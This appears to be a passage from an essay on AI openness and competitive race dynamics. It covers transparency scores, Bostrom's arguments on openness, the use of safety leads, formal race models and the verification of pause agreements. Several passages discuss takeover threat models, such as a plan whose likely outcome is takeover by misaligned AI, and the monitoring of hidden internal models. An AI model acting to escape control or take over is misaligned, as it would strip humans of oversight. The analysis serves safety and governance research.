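Wan and colleagues interpret the fall in 2025 as a reversal of earlier progress, but this is hard to judge because they made several indicators stricter that year and scored a different set of companies. The 2024 average was also high largely because companies disclosed new information, on an average of 16.6 indicators, in the reports they wrote for the index. Without those points the 2024 average would have been about 41, the same as in 2025. So transparency may have changed little over the three years, apart from a brief period when most companies agreed to researchers' requests for information. The share of companies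 that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

Some companies have become more secretive. Between 2024 and 2025, Meta's transparency score fell by 29 points and the French developer Mistral's fell by 37. Changes to the indicators can't fully explain these drops, because IBM's score rose to 95 under the same rules. AI21 Labs published the training compute and energy use of its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

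The scores also show that a developer can release its model's weights and still disclose little about how it made the model. The five developers of open-weight models averaged about 50, compared with about 35 for the eight others, but IBM and AI21 Labs account for the whole difference. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged only 30. Their models were far more widely used than IBM's, so people who used an open model were typically using one from a developer that disclosed less than the average closed-model developer.

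Publication counts are a weaker measure because they don't show what a paper leaves out. The GPT-4 report would count as a publication, even though nobody could build GPT-4 from its roughly 100 pages. DeepMind published 12% of the most-cited AI papers of 2022, according to figures from the search company Zeta Alpha reported by Sifted. That share is still a useful baseline from before DeepMind's stricter rules.

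Since 2020, developers have cut back most on sharing their training data and methods. Six of the 13 companies in the 2025 index, including OpenAI and Google, scored zero for disclosing basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. Chinese developers still publish detailed papers on their methods, but rarely their data. Weights have become much easier to get, at least for models somewhat behind the frontier.

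Developers also disclose more about safety than about how they train their models. Most companies in the index published evaluations of their flagship models' capabilities and risks, but often with too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. Commercial secrecy limits these disclosures too, as when Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's assessment.

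## Does openness speed up AI development or tighten the race?

Developers publish for their own reasons, but their choices affect everyone else. In 2017 Bostrom asked whether the world should want more openness, by which he mostly meant releasing source code promptly and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas. Most leading AI laboratories largely did this at the time. He judged openness by its effect on the control problem, which is how to make very advanced AI do what its designers intend, and the political problem, which is how to ensure that whoever holds such AI uses it for the common good.

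Bostrom concluded that openness probably speeds up AI research a little. He was more concerned that it would leave competitors closer together in the last stage of the race, when a leader might most need time.

### The effect on total research

In the short term, free sharing spreads techniques that already exist. Bostrom expected this gain to be small, because so much was already public.

Over several years, openness can also slow research by reducing the reward for it. Suppose a laboratory could spend $100 million to find a better training method, which would earn it $150 million if it kept the method secret but only $60 million if rivals could use it at once. If it has to publish, it won't do the research, and nobody gets the method. But openness also cuts duplicated work and patent disputes, and makes existing technology cheaper. Bostrom therefore thought people might be better off even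 if research slowed slightly, but not if it slowed a lot.

The effect of openness also depends on whether a developer chooses it or has it imposed. When one laboratory gives its results away, its rivals can still profit from their own secrets, so they have about as much reason to invest as before. A law or professional norm that made everyone publish would reduce the reward for investing for all of them. Bostrom's best guess was that voluntary openness by one developer speeds up progress, especially in theory, while a general rule could speed it up or slow it down. Even the voluntary case is uncertain, since he cites a model by the economist Gilles Saint-Paul in which, under some assumptions, free inventions displace so much commercial research that growth falls.

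Google's publication of the transformer fits Bostrom's guess about voluntary openness. It gave the whole field a better design, and companies later invested far more in language models.

There is less evidence about general rules on openness, but Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyse the economics of one in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*. In their analysis, a developer licenses its model to a customer, who adapts it for an application, and a competing model arrives later. The customer gets better at working with the first model by using it, so the developer may charge a low fee at first to keep the customer for longer. A rule requiring full openness makes the competitor's model so easy to adopt that the developer can no longer expect the customer to stay. The developer therefore raises its fee while it can, and the customer may do less with the model. If this loss is larger than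 the later gain from easier switching, the rule leaves society worse off, which Xu and colleagues call an "openness trap". The trap can disappear if the customer's experience carries over to other models. The analysis holds the quality of the models fixed, so it concerns the use of AI and does not answer Bostrom's question about research.

Some rules encourage openness without requiring it, such as the EU AI Act's exemption of open-source models from some documentation duties. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) find in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* that developers generally prefer to close a model as its performance rises, because a strong model earns plenty without outsiders improving it. A modest exemption would therefore probably lead developers to open weaker models but keep the strongest ones closed.

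So far, fast followers haven't stopped investment in AI, and capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year. One reason is that customers still pay a substantial premium for the best closed models in coding, as Interconnects observed. That premium might not last. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) pointed out that the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic depend on frontier AI remaining scarce. If it didn't, open models might slow down too. According to *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, their developers largely benefit from work that closed labs paid for, if the accusations of distillation are true.

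Openness has not made research dwindle, as some feared, but the biggest spenders have also become more secretive. Nobody knows how much they would invest if they had to publish everything.

### Whether faster progress is desirable

Bostrom expected faster AI progress to bring large near-term benefits in areas such as transport and medicine. In the long term, he thought whether faster progress is better depended on whose welfare counts. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so people alive today might gain a great deal if superintelligent AI came sooner and prevented most deaths. Someone who cares equally about future generations would worry more about permanent catastrophe than about delay.

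A small speed-up has limited benefit even for people alive today. By Bostrom's figure, developing such an AI a month earlier would save at most about 0.08% of them. If the faster pace also raised the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected loss of life would exceed the gain.

Faster progress also leaves less time to prepare. Bostrom noted that safety researchers would probably share their work anyway, so a general move towards openness would speed up other AI research more than safety research. He also thought faster progress might help, because superintelligent AI could prevent other catastrophes, such as an engineered pandemic, if it arrived before them. He gave these effects little weight because he didn't expect slightly more openness to change the date of advanced AI by much.

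### Shared methods and a closer race

Bostrom expected openness to produce more developers near the frontier, because developers who share algorithms differ mainly in computing power and data. He thought having more close rivals would make restraint harder. If each rival independently has a 10% chance of going ahead without adequate safeguards, the chance that at least one does is 27% with three rivals and 88% with twenty.

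Openness has increased the number of capable developers. DeepSeek published its method for training a reasoning model, and others soon reproduced and improved it. In July 2026, Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* described Moonshot as scaling up known techniques to compete directly with Anthropic and OpenAI using "far, far fewer resources".

But short leads have other causes besides openness. OpenAI and Anthropic disclose little about how they train their models, yet they overtake each other within weeks. Staff movement, similar budgets and the knowledge that something is possible can keep competitors close even when they publish very little, so a developer that stopped publishing today could not count on a long lead.

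Computing power still separates developers, as Bostrom predicted. *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026) argues that developers behind the frontier could not use today's open models to start an intelligence explosion, because the models aren't good enough and AI research needs too much computing power. danielms also thinks that the gap between open models and the leaders' internal ones is probably widening, and that the urgent task is to stop frontier development. danielms has a possible conflict of interest, as an employee of a company that hosts open models, but Epoch AI also expects computing power to give the leaders an advantage in research.

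### The lead as time for safety work

In Bostrom's main example, a developer has a fully working advanced AI but needs six more months to design, build and test a way to control it. The developer can't do all of this work in advance if some of it requires the finished system. A developer with a year's lead could stop for six months and still be ahead. One with a month's lead would have to skip most of the work or let a rival, perhaps a less careful one, overtake it.

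The best open model is about three months behind the closed frontier on Raschka's index. If every closed developer paused and open developers continued at their recent pace, an open model could match today's best public model in about three months, with half of Bostrom's six months remaining.

A single company has much less time, because its closest rivals may be only weeks behind. An unreleased model might give one of the leaders a longer lead, but the others have unreleased models too. For now, only several companies acting together could pause for even three months without another developer catching up.

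Slowing down makes a lead last longer than stopping does. If a leader is *L* months ahead and progresses at a fraction *s* of its rival's pace, the rival catches up after

*L* / (1 − *s*)

months. At half pace, a three-month lead lasts six months. The leader could then spend half its effort on safety throughout that time, if progress is proportional to effort, but this adds up to only three months of full-time work.

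Bostrom also considered a safe AI that performs worse than an unsafe one, for example by running a hundred times slower. If effective compute doubles every 6 months, as in the earlier example of an intelligence explosion, that slowdown cancels a lead of about 40 months. A three-month lead would offset a slowdown of about 30%. Developers with short leads can therefore stay ahead only if their safety measures don't slow their systems drastically.

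Later plans treat the lead as a budget in a similar way. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, orders plans by how much political support they need:

| Plan | Who secures the time | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| A | Countries cooperating closely | About 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company with little support | Almost none |

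Bostrom's six months would fit within Plan C, but only if the leader were well ahead of every rival.

A more detailed version of Plan C, summarised in *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, assumes a lead of 1 to 12 months. The company keeps developing its AI systems until they are capable enough to take over safety research, then stops and uses most of its lead to make them trustworthy. It saves the rest because those systems will also need time to build their successors safely.

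Stopping late helps because AI can do much of the safety work by then. If AI tripled the pace of that work, three months would yield nine months' worth, more than Bostrom's example required. But the plan's designers expect human understanding to become the bottleneck, since people would have to check the results. They also say the plan's most likely outcome is arguably a takeover by AI that doesn't share human goals. A lead of a few months is better than none, but it may not be enough.

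According to the same plan, a leader loses little by slowing down if its followers progress mainly by copying it, because they slow down too. This weakens Bostrom's argument, because openness can make followers depend on the leader as well as bring them closer to it. A leader in this position could slow the whole field, but that doesn't help much at present, because no single company supplies all the ideas and the leading companies could each continue without the others.

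### Openness and the distribution of power

A closer race makes it less likely that one developer becomes powerful enough to keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself. Bostrom quotes Elon Musk, who said when he helped found OpenAI that the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI".

Many people still consider this the strongest argument for openness. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute made this argument to MIT Technology Review, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). Three providers account for about 88% of American businesses' API use, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), written by an employee of the AI company Reflection. Open models let those businesses leave the three providers, but they haven't ended the concentration.

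Who gains power from openness depends on what is scarce. If computing power is the scarce resource, sharing algorithms helps those who can buy the most chips, mainly large companies and governments. Bostrom pointed out that someone who would rather see advanced AI controlled by existing powers than by an unknown laboratory might therefore favour openness.

If the bottleneck is a final insight that runs on ordinary hardware, openness helps small groups instead. Bostrom illustrates this with a simple model. Building advanced AI requires *k* key ideas, and a lone researcher has a probability *p* of finding each one in the time available. A group of *n* people who share their ideas finds each one with probability *q* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The group is therefore

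(*q*/*p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

times as likely as the lone researcher to find all of them. Suppose *p* is 1%, the group has ten people, and three ideas are missing. If everyone works in secret, the group is about 870 times as likely to succeed. If others have already published two of the ideas, it is only 9.6 times as likely, which is roughly in proportion to its size.

Computing power looks like the more important bottleneck so far, since it explains most of the difference in performance between language models. Openness has let smaller companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot compete, but even they have far more chips than a small research group. One unexpected discovery could still change this, as reasoning models did for a while.

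Dividing power among more developers may also make it harder for them to cooperate. Bostrom uses "singleton" for a world with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, such as a democratic world government or a dictatorship. He thought openness made a singleton less likely, and that this could be catastrophic. If some future weapon is cheap to build and very hard to defend against, the chance that somebody uses it rises with the number of groups that can build it. Independent AI owners might also create ever more digital workers, possibly with feelings, until each earned barely enough to pay for its electricity and hardware. A country that banned this might only drive the work abroad.

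Bostrom doubted that many AI systems would keep one another in check. Competition among humans did little to protect the other human species that once shared the planet. Systems built from the same published code might also share a flaw and fail together. Moonshot's Kimi K2, which closely followed the design of DeepSeek's V3, is some evidence of such similarity. But no one has yet had to rely on one AI to restrain a more dangerous one, so whether diversity would help remains unknown.

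Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, is more worried about which states lead in AI than about how many developers there are. He writes in *Our position on open-weights models* that his primary concern is an authoritarian government with AI more powerful than America's, and that it is "irrelevant" whether its models have open weights. He also calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and says Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open weights. He is right that open weights don't matter in the case of a secret military model, but his argument applies less well to published methods, which could help an authoritarian government build one.

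### Outside scrutiny and wider benefits

Outsiders can't work on either the safety or the performance of a system that its developer keeps entirely secret. Bostrom suggested that openness might help safety more than performance. Developers quickly find out when a system performs badly, but they can mistakenly believe that it is safe for much longer. Outsiders have less reason to share that optimism. They may also be more willing to work on safety, because everyone benefits from it and a company captures only part of the value.

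Open weights have made this kind of research easier. With the weights, a university can inspect a model's internal activity, retrain the model and repeat an experiment years later. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists easier study as one of the safety benefits of open models, along with distributed power and fewer single points of failure. Developers of closed models can invite outsiders in, as Anthropic did with METR, but they decide whom to invite and what the public gets to read.

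Open models also reach people whom commercial developers neglect. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for the Māori language, and farmers in East Africa who use a small model to identify diseased cassava leaves without a phone signal. Open models can also save money for customers whom commercial developers already serve. The researcher Nagle told MIT Sloan that most organisations don't need to pay six times as much for a small improvement in performance.

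None of these benefits requires the most capable models to be open, and critics mostly object to opening those models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that a developer can't monitor a downloaded copy for abuse or update its safeguards, and proposes keeping only the most dangerous class of systems closed. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also proposes tiers of release, based on demonstrated safety.

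Bostrom wrote before model weights were central to the debate over openness. Releasing them strengthens the arguments both for and against openness, because it gives safety researchers much more to study than a paper does but also gives malicious users a finished system.

A delay before comparable open models appear has some value even if nobody can prevent them. Barry reports the lag in hacking skills in Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. During those months, defenders can use closed models to find and repair flaws before anyone can download a model with similar skills and remove its safeguards. This is another way to use a lead, and it doesn't require the leader to pause.

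Bostrom considered openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", provided that it didn't reveal too much else. But safety techniques can be hard to separate from other AI advances. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI from human judgements, partly to make it follow people's intentions. The technique later helped turn language models into products such as ChatGPT, so it also contributed to the race.

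Rivals also might not use a safety technique that a company shares. According to the plan for a leading company described above, competitors will adopt a shared solution if it requires few resources and ignore it if it slows them down much. Reducing the resources that safety techniques require may therefore do as much good as publishing them. Even so, publishing makes more sense for safety techniques than for most other research, because a company gains little if a competitor's AI goes out of control.

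Krakovna recommended in 2016 that the leading companies agree on what each of them should share. She considered it extremely unsafe to release all the code needed to run an advanced AI, but thought releasing none of it would also be a mistake. An agreement would be hard to enforce, because outsiders can't easily tell how much a company is holding back.

### Can openness be a promise to share?

Rivals have less reason to cut corners if they expect to benefit whoever wins. Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth *V*, and the winner gives the loser a share *s*. The winner keeps (1 − *s*)*V* and the loser gets *sV*, so winning is worth

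(1 − 2*s*)*V*

more than losing. If the loser gets a quarter, the extra reward for winning is half the prize. If the loser gets half, neither has a selfish reason to rush. Bostrom hoped that openness might create such an expectation, especially if it became a lasting norm, and that this would build goodwill between competitors.

However, he also saw an attraction in being open early and closed later. Information published many years before advanced AI will have spread widely by the final stage, so a laboratory that shares it early gives up little advantage. It could benefit from openness now and become secretive when a lead starts to matter. But rivals can foresee this. If a developer is free to stop sharing just before it wins, its openness today does not assure them that it will share the prize, and they have as much reason to race as before.

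OpenAI and Meta are examples of this. Both championed openness and later kept their best models closed. They had reasons to change their policies, but a competitor that had relied on their openness would have been disappointed.

China's openness could also be temporary. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for more open source and sharing, but also for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that the government has not yet decided how to balance the two. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the United States to develop safer open models so that the world doesn't depend on Chinese ones.

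Releasing weights is a stronger commitment than announcing a policy, because a developer can't take them back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats this irreversibility as a risk, but irreversibility also assures others that they can keep using the model. The commitment doesn't extend to future models, so a company that has released ten can still withhold the next one, even though it might matter more.

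Bostrom mentioned in a note that moving from closed to open may be easier than moving back, so a cautious developer might start closed to keep both options. That is sensible for safety but worsens the problem of trust. He suggested more dependable ways to align rivals' interests, such as running joint projects or owning shares in one another, which gives each a claim on the other's profits even if the other stops publishing.

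### What cannot yet be tested

Bostrom was mostly right about the direction in which openness would affect competition. Openness has spread methods, brought more developers near the frontier, and made the differences between them depend more on computing power. He was also right that a commitment to openness is weak if the developer can reverse it.

His most important claim is untested, because no developer has had a finished advanced AI that it could control only after six months of extra work. Nobody knows whether a company in that position would stop, or whether its rivals would overtake it if it did. OpenAI's two-week pause in July 2026 shows that a leading company can briefly stop part of its work under heavy competition, but it is little evidence of what would happen in a six-month pause with far more at stake.

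The effect of openness on the total speed of research is also hard to isolate, because we can't observe how AI would have developed if the transformer had been kept secret. Disclosure has declined since 2020, but spending on chips, the use of AI in research and the number of competitors all grew over the same period, which makes it hard to attribute any change in speed to the decline.

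## Is a race safer when rivals know how close they are?

A developer can keep its methods and code secret and still tell everyone how capable its systems are. Learning where they stand gives rivals less reason to cut corners on safety if they are far apart, and more reason if they are almost level. In the best-known model of the problem, such knowledge usually adds to the danger. In later work, the effect depends on how strongly a small lead determines who wins. It also changes if rivals can make an agreement.

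### A race with one prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c*, with every value between 0 and *μ* equally likely. It then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

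A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Abandoning all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, so *μ* shows how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. If *μ* is 10, a weak team usually can't catch a strong one by taking risks. If *μ* is 0.5, any team can overtake a rival that takes full precautions.

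### What the teams choose

Armstrong and colleagues look for an equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own level of safety. When nobody knows any team's capability, even their own, all teams choose the same *s*. If one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* − (1 − *e*)*s* = *es* more than losing, so the team gains *εes*/*μ*. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and its AI is now more likely to fail, which costs *ε*/*n*. Gain and cost balance when

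*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

If this is above 1, every team chooses full safety.

When each team knows only its own capability *x*, stronger teams can afford more safety. Suppose they all choose *s* = *kx*. Scores are then (1 − *k*)*x*, so lowering safety by *ε* helps as much as an extra *ε*/(1 − *k*) of capability. A team wins if the other *n* − 1 are all weaker, which has probability (*x*/*μ*)<sup>*n*−1</sup>. Balancing gain and cost again gives *ek*(*n* − 1) = 1 − *k*, and therefore

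*s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1)

When everyone knows every capability, what matters is the gap *Δ* between the two strongest teams. If the leader chooses *s*, the second team can win only by choosing a little less than *s* − *Δ*. It would then expect a payoff of about *s* − *Δ*, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* if it let the leader win. Overtaking isn't worthwhile if *es* is no more than *Δ*, so the leader can go as high as

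*s* = *Δ*/*e*

The probability of disaster is the average of 1 − *s* over all possible winners. The average winner has capability *μn*/(*n* + 1), and the average gap between the top two is *μ*/(*n* + 1), which leads to these formulas:

| What teams know | Probability of disaster | If *μ* is larger |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − *μ*/(*en*), for *μ* below *en* | 0 |
| Their own capability | 1 − *μn*/[(*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)], for *μ* below *en* − *e* + 1 | (*en* − *e* + 1)<sup>*n*</sup>/[(*n* + 1)*μ*<sup>*n*</sup>] |
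| Everyone's capability | 1 − *μ*/[*e*(*n* + 1)], for *μ* below *e* | 1 − *μ*/[*e*(*n* + 1)] + (*μ* − *e*)<sup>*n*+1</sup>/[*e*(*n* + 1)*μ*<sup>*n*</sup>] |

Some examples show how much the answer varies:

| Teams | *e* | *μ* | Nothing known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
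| 2 | 1 | 10 | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| 5 | 1 | 10 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

In the first example, teams that know nothing set safety at *s* = 2/(1 × 2) = 1, so there is no risk. Teams that know only their own capability set safety at half of it, *x*/2. The winner's capability then averages 4/3 and its safety 2/3, which leaves a 33% risk. If all capabilities are public, the average gap is also 2/3, but gaps above 1 can't raise safety any further, so the risk is 42%.

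Public knowledge is safer than private knowledge in the third example because enmity is lower. With two teams, halving *e* from 1 to 0.5 doubles the safety that a leader can maintain for a given gap, but raises the safety of a team that knows only its own capability by a third. At this level of enmity, public knowledge remains safer until *μ* reaches about 1.67.

The last two examples show that extra teams can make a race safer or more dangerous. When capabilities are private, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, which is less likely with five teams than with two. When capabilities are public, extra teams make the race more dangerous because they narrow the gap between the top two.

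Ignorance is always safest in this model, but it is no longer a realistic option. Armstrong and colleagues wrote in 2013 that developers were effectively ignorant of their own capability, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Today's developers can test their models and measure how fast they are improving, so the remaining choice is between keeping that knowledge private and making it public.

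### When a small lead does not settle the race

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace this with a race between two states in which luck also matters. A state whose score is *d* higher than its rival's wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*md*))

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. If *m* is 0, the outcome is a coin toss. As *m* grows, the model approaches the original one.

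Consider two rivals who know that they are exactly level. If one lowers its safety by *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *mε*/4. That is worth *es* per unit of probability, and the extra risk of disaster costs *ε*/2. Both therefore choose *s* = 2/(*me*), or full safety if this is above 1. With *e* at 0.9, the results are:

| Decisiveness *m* | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.1 | Risk of disaster between level rivals |
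|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 0% |
| 3 | 57% | 26% |
| 6 | 65% | 63% |
| 20 | 88% | 89% |

More decisive races are usually more dangerous because cutting corners raises the chance of winning by more. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that when capabilities are unknown or private, risk rises with decisiveness unless there is no risk at all. When capabilities are public, risk is higher in an extremely decisive race than in one that is almost pure luck.

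Decisiveness (*m*) also determines whether revealing capabilities makes a race safer. Doing so makes closely matched rivals more reckless and distant rivals more relaxed. When *m* is high, the first effect matters more, and secrecy can be safer. As *m* falls, closely matched rivals who know each other's capabilities quickly lose the temptation to cut corners. Weak states that don't know how strong their rival is change their behaviour much more slowly, so public knowledge becomes safer.

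In one simulated race, with *μ* at 1.44 and *e* at 0.9, the crossover came at *m* = 6. With the same values, the formulas in the table above give a risk of 49% under both private and public knowledge when the higher score always wins. So even in a very decisive race, secrecy may offer little or no protection.

### Evidence from history and an experiment

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with Cold War cases. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, which publicly showed that it was slightly ahead, and the United States rushed to launch its own satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race.

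Their example of dangerous secrecy is the competition to build long-range missiles. Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were making missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by rapidly building more missiles. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4, compared with its own 40.

This last case is weaker than it looks, because the United States kept building missiles after learning the truth and had more than 1,000 by 1965. The Sputnik case shows that a visible rival can speed up a programme, but it gives less evidence about whether the programme became more dangerous.

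In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave when they can see a rival's choices. The 338 participants raced in pairs. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or drawing, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

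The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful with a 90% maximum than with 60%, and that players' general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. In later exploratory analysis, players chose Unsafe more often when they were behind. The odds of an Unsafe choice were also about 1.8 times as high when the rival had just made one.

This fits the idea that being visibly behind encourages risk-taking, but the experiment had no version with hidden positions, so its results can't establish whether secrecy would have helped. The players also risked only their own winnings, not a disaster for everyone.

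### How well the models fit AI development

AI companies release new models every few weeks or months rather than racing to one finish line, and even a model from a company that is behind could cause harm. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider a version of the race in which the loser's safety matters too. If both teams' safety matters equally, the risk in the first example above, with nothing known, rises from 0% to 50%. Each team takes less care because part of its caution now benefits a rival whose success it doesn't value.

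The present race is also less decisive because it has no finish line. A company that leads by a few points gains customers for a while, but its rivals stay in business and often overtake it. Judging by the models, openness about capabilities is more likely to reduce risk than to increase it in these conditions. This could reverse if developers came to believe the next small lead would decide everything. Emery-Xu and colleagues likewise favour public knowledge early in a race and secrecy in its final stages, but perhaps nobody will know when the final stages have begun.

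Safety doesn't always slow development. Training language models on human judgements, for example, made them both easier to direct and more useful. If developers can reach some level of safety without slowing down, they have no reason to go below it. But Stafford, Trager and Dafoe warn in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) of risk compensation, in which a state responds to safer technology by deploying a more powerful and dangerous version than it otherwise would. In their model, small safety improvements can therefore increase the total risk, though further improvements always reduce it once the technology is safe enough.

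The trade-off between safety and speed can also come from limited resources, since a company can't use the same chips and engineers for both at once. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts spending from safety to speed. This supports the view that crowded races are more dangerous, even if what rivals know doesn't change.

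The assumption of fixed capabilities matters most, because real developers can respond to news by investing more or copying the leader. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, both states learn over time, and the laggard may catch up. If the two are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is very weak, the laggard waits instead of cutting corners on safety, and a gap is safer than a close race. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, it cuts corners because that is its best chance of winning, and the risk falls if it catches up.

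A moderate gap can therefore be more dangerous than a tie, a result that is impossible in the original model. China's leading developers are highly capable and a few months behind, so they are closer to the second kind of laggard. It is much harder to judge whether their government is hostile enough to gamble, or believes it needs to.

### What scores and safety reports reveal

Rivals can use benchmark scores to estimate roughly how capable a released model is, but not what its developer has kept for internal use. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore know that their released models are close in capability, but each has to guess whether the other is secretly far ahead. They could easily have both the incentive to rush that comes from being evenly matched and the fear that comes from secrecy.

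System cards, the reports on abilities and risks that developers publish with their models, can reveal more than a score, because a warning about a dangerous new ability also suggests that the model is advanced. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that this unreleased model had found serious flaws in widely used software, and gave defenders restricted access to fix them. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing".

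OpenAI expanded its own cybersecurity access programme soon afterwards, but the programme had been running since February, and public records can't show whether the warning changed OpenAI's plans. The evidence from mathematics is clearer. OpenAI reported that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

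In Ding's model, a laboratory that finds a danger decides whether to publish a warning. The warning helps defenders but may lead a rival to speed up. Laboratories with the most valuable leads have the most to lose, so they stay silent more often. Suppose 60% of the laboratories that find a danger are well ahead, and these publish half as often as the others. A sensible rival that sees a warning would then put the chance that it came from a laboratory that is well ahead at 43%, not 60%.

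Voluntary warnings still reduce the overall risk of an accident if a laboratory publishes them only to prevent one. The laboratory would suffer from the accident too, so it publishes only when the help to defenders outweighs the danger from a faster rival. Paying laboratories to publish removes this safeguard. They publish more warnings, but each may also become more likely to make the rival speed up. A confidential channel, used alongside public warnings, lets laboratories disclose dangers to the people who need to fix them without telling every competitor how advanced their models are. This can greatly reduce the chance that a public warning triggers a faster race.

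### Sharing technology in return for restraint

Rivals who know their positions could also make a deal. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model an arrangement in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard gives up the most dangerous line of research. They base it on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries renounce nuclear weapons and receive help with civilian nuclear technology, some of it from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

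A leader can persuade a laggard to stay out of the race by sharing technology, even where offering money would fail. If the leader offered yearly payments, it would eventually be so far ahead that it could stop paying. The laggard would foresee this and refuse the deal. Shared technology keeps the laggard strong enough to rejoin the race, so the leader has a lasting reason to keep its promise.

When being first is very valuable, such a deal works only if the gap is neither too large nor too small. A leader that is far ahead has little reason to share, while a laggard that is close behind has too good a chance of winning to give up. Both sides therefore need to know roughly how large the gap is, although Stafford and Trager show that they don't need to monitor each other perfectly.

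Only nine of the roughly 40 countries that could build nuclear weapons have done so, partly because of alliances with nuclear powers. Some critics think civilian nuclear assistance spread weapons technology. AI would be harder to share safely, because a general-purpose model that helps with medicine may also help build its successor. A leader also has less to offer a laggard that can already get much of the leader's technology from open models or through distillation.

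### What an agreement would need to verify

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Amodei agreed, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses these remarks to introduce a model of two companies that would each prefer to stop if the other did.

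Each company in the model can stop racing permanently, but its rival learns of this only after a delay. During the delay, the company that stopped falls behind and is still exposed to a disaster caused by the other. If the delay is too long, both may race until a disaster happens, even though they would have stopped if they could observe each other. Faster monitoring reduces what a company loses by stopping first, but it also reduces what it loses by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped. When trust is moderate, a partial improvement in monitoring can therefore break an agreement to stop that a larger improvement would restore.

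Monitoring also has to cover unreleased models. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two companies can limit their progress to the speed at which safety research advances, a fraction *g* of full speed. If each can hide its internal models for a time *L*, a cheat can build up a lead of

*L*(1 − *g*)

before its rival responds. If companies had agreed to progress at half speed, a cheat could use a delay of 114 days, like the estimated one before the release of Claude Fable 5, to gain 57 days of full-speed progress, which is more than the leads that now separate the top American companies.

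How much this delay in discovering cheating matters depends on how dangerous development is. In the model, companies race even with very short delays if the risk is low enough. If the risk is high enough, restraint can survive any delay, because each company would rather avoid disaster than get ahead. Between these extremes, restraint may depend on how quickly a rival can discover cheating. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators such as METR could work inside companies to shorten the delay.

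Inspectors would need access to internal models and research data at every company that could overtake the others, including those in other countries. They would also need better measurements. Even with inside access, METR could only estimate that the speed-up at Anthropic was roughly between 1.3 and 3 times. With errors that large, an inspector could not reliably tell whether a company was progressing at the agreed half speed or at three-quarters speed.

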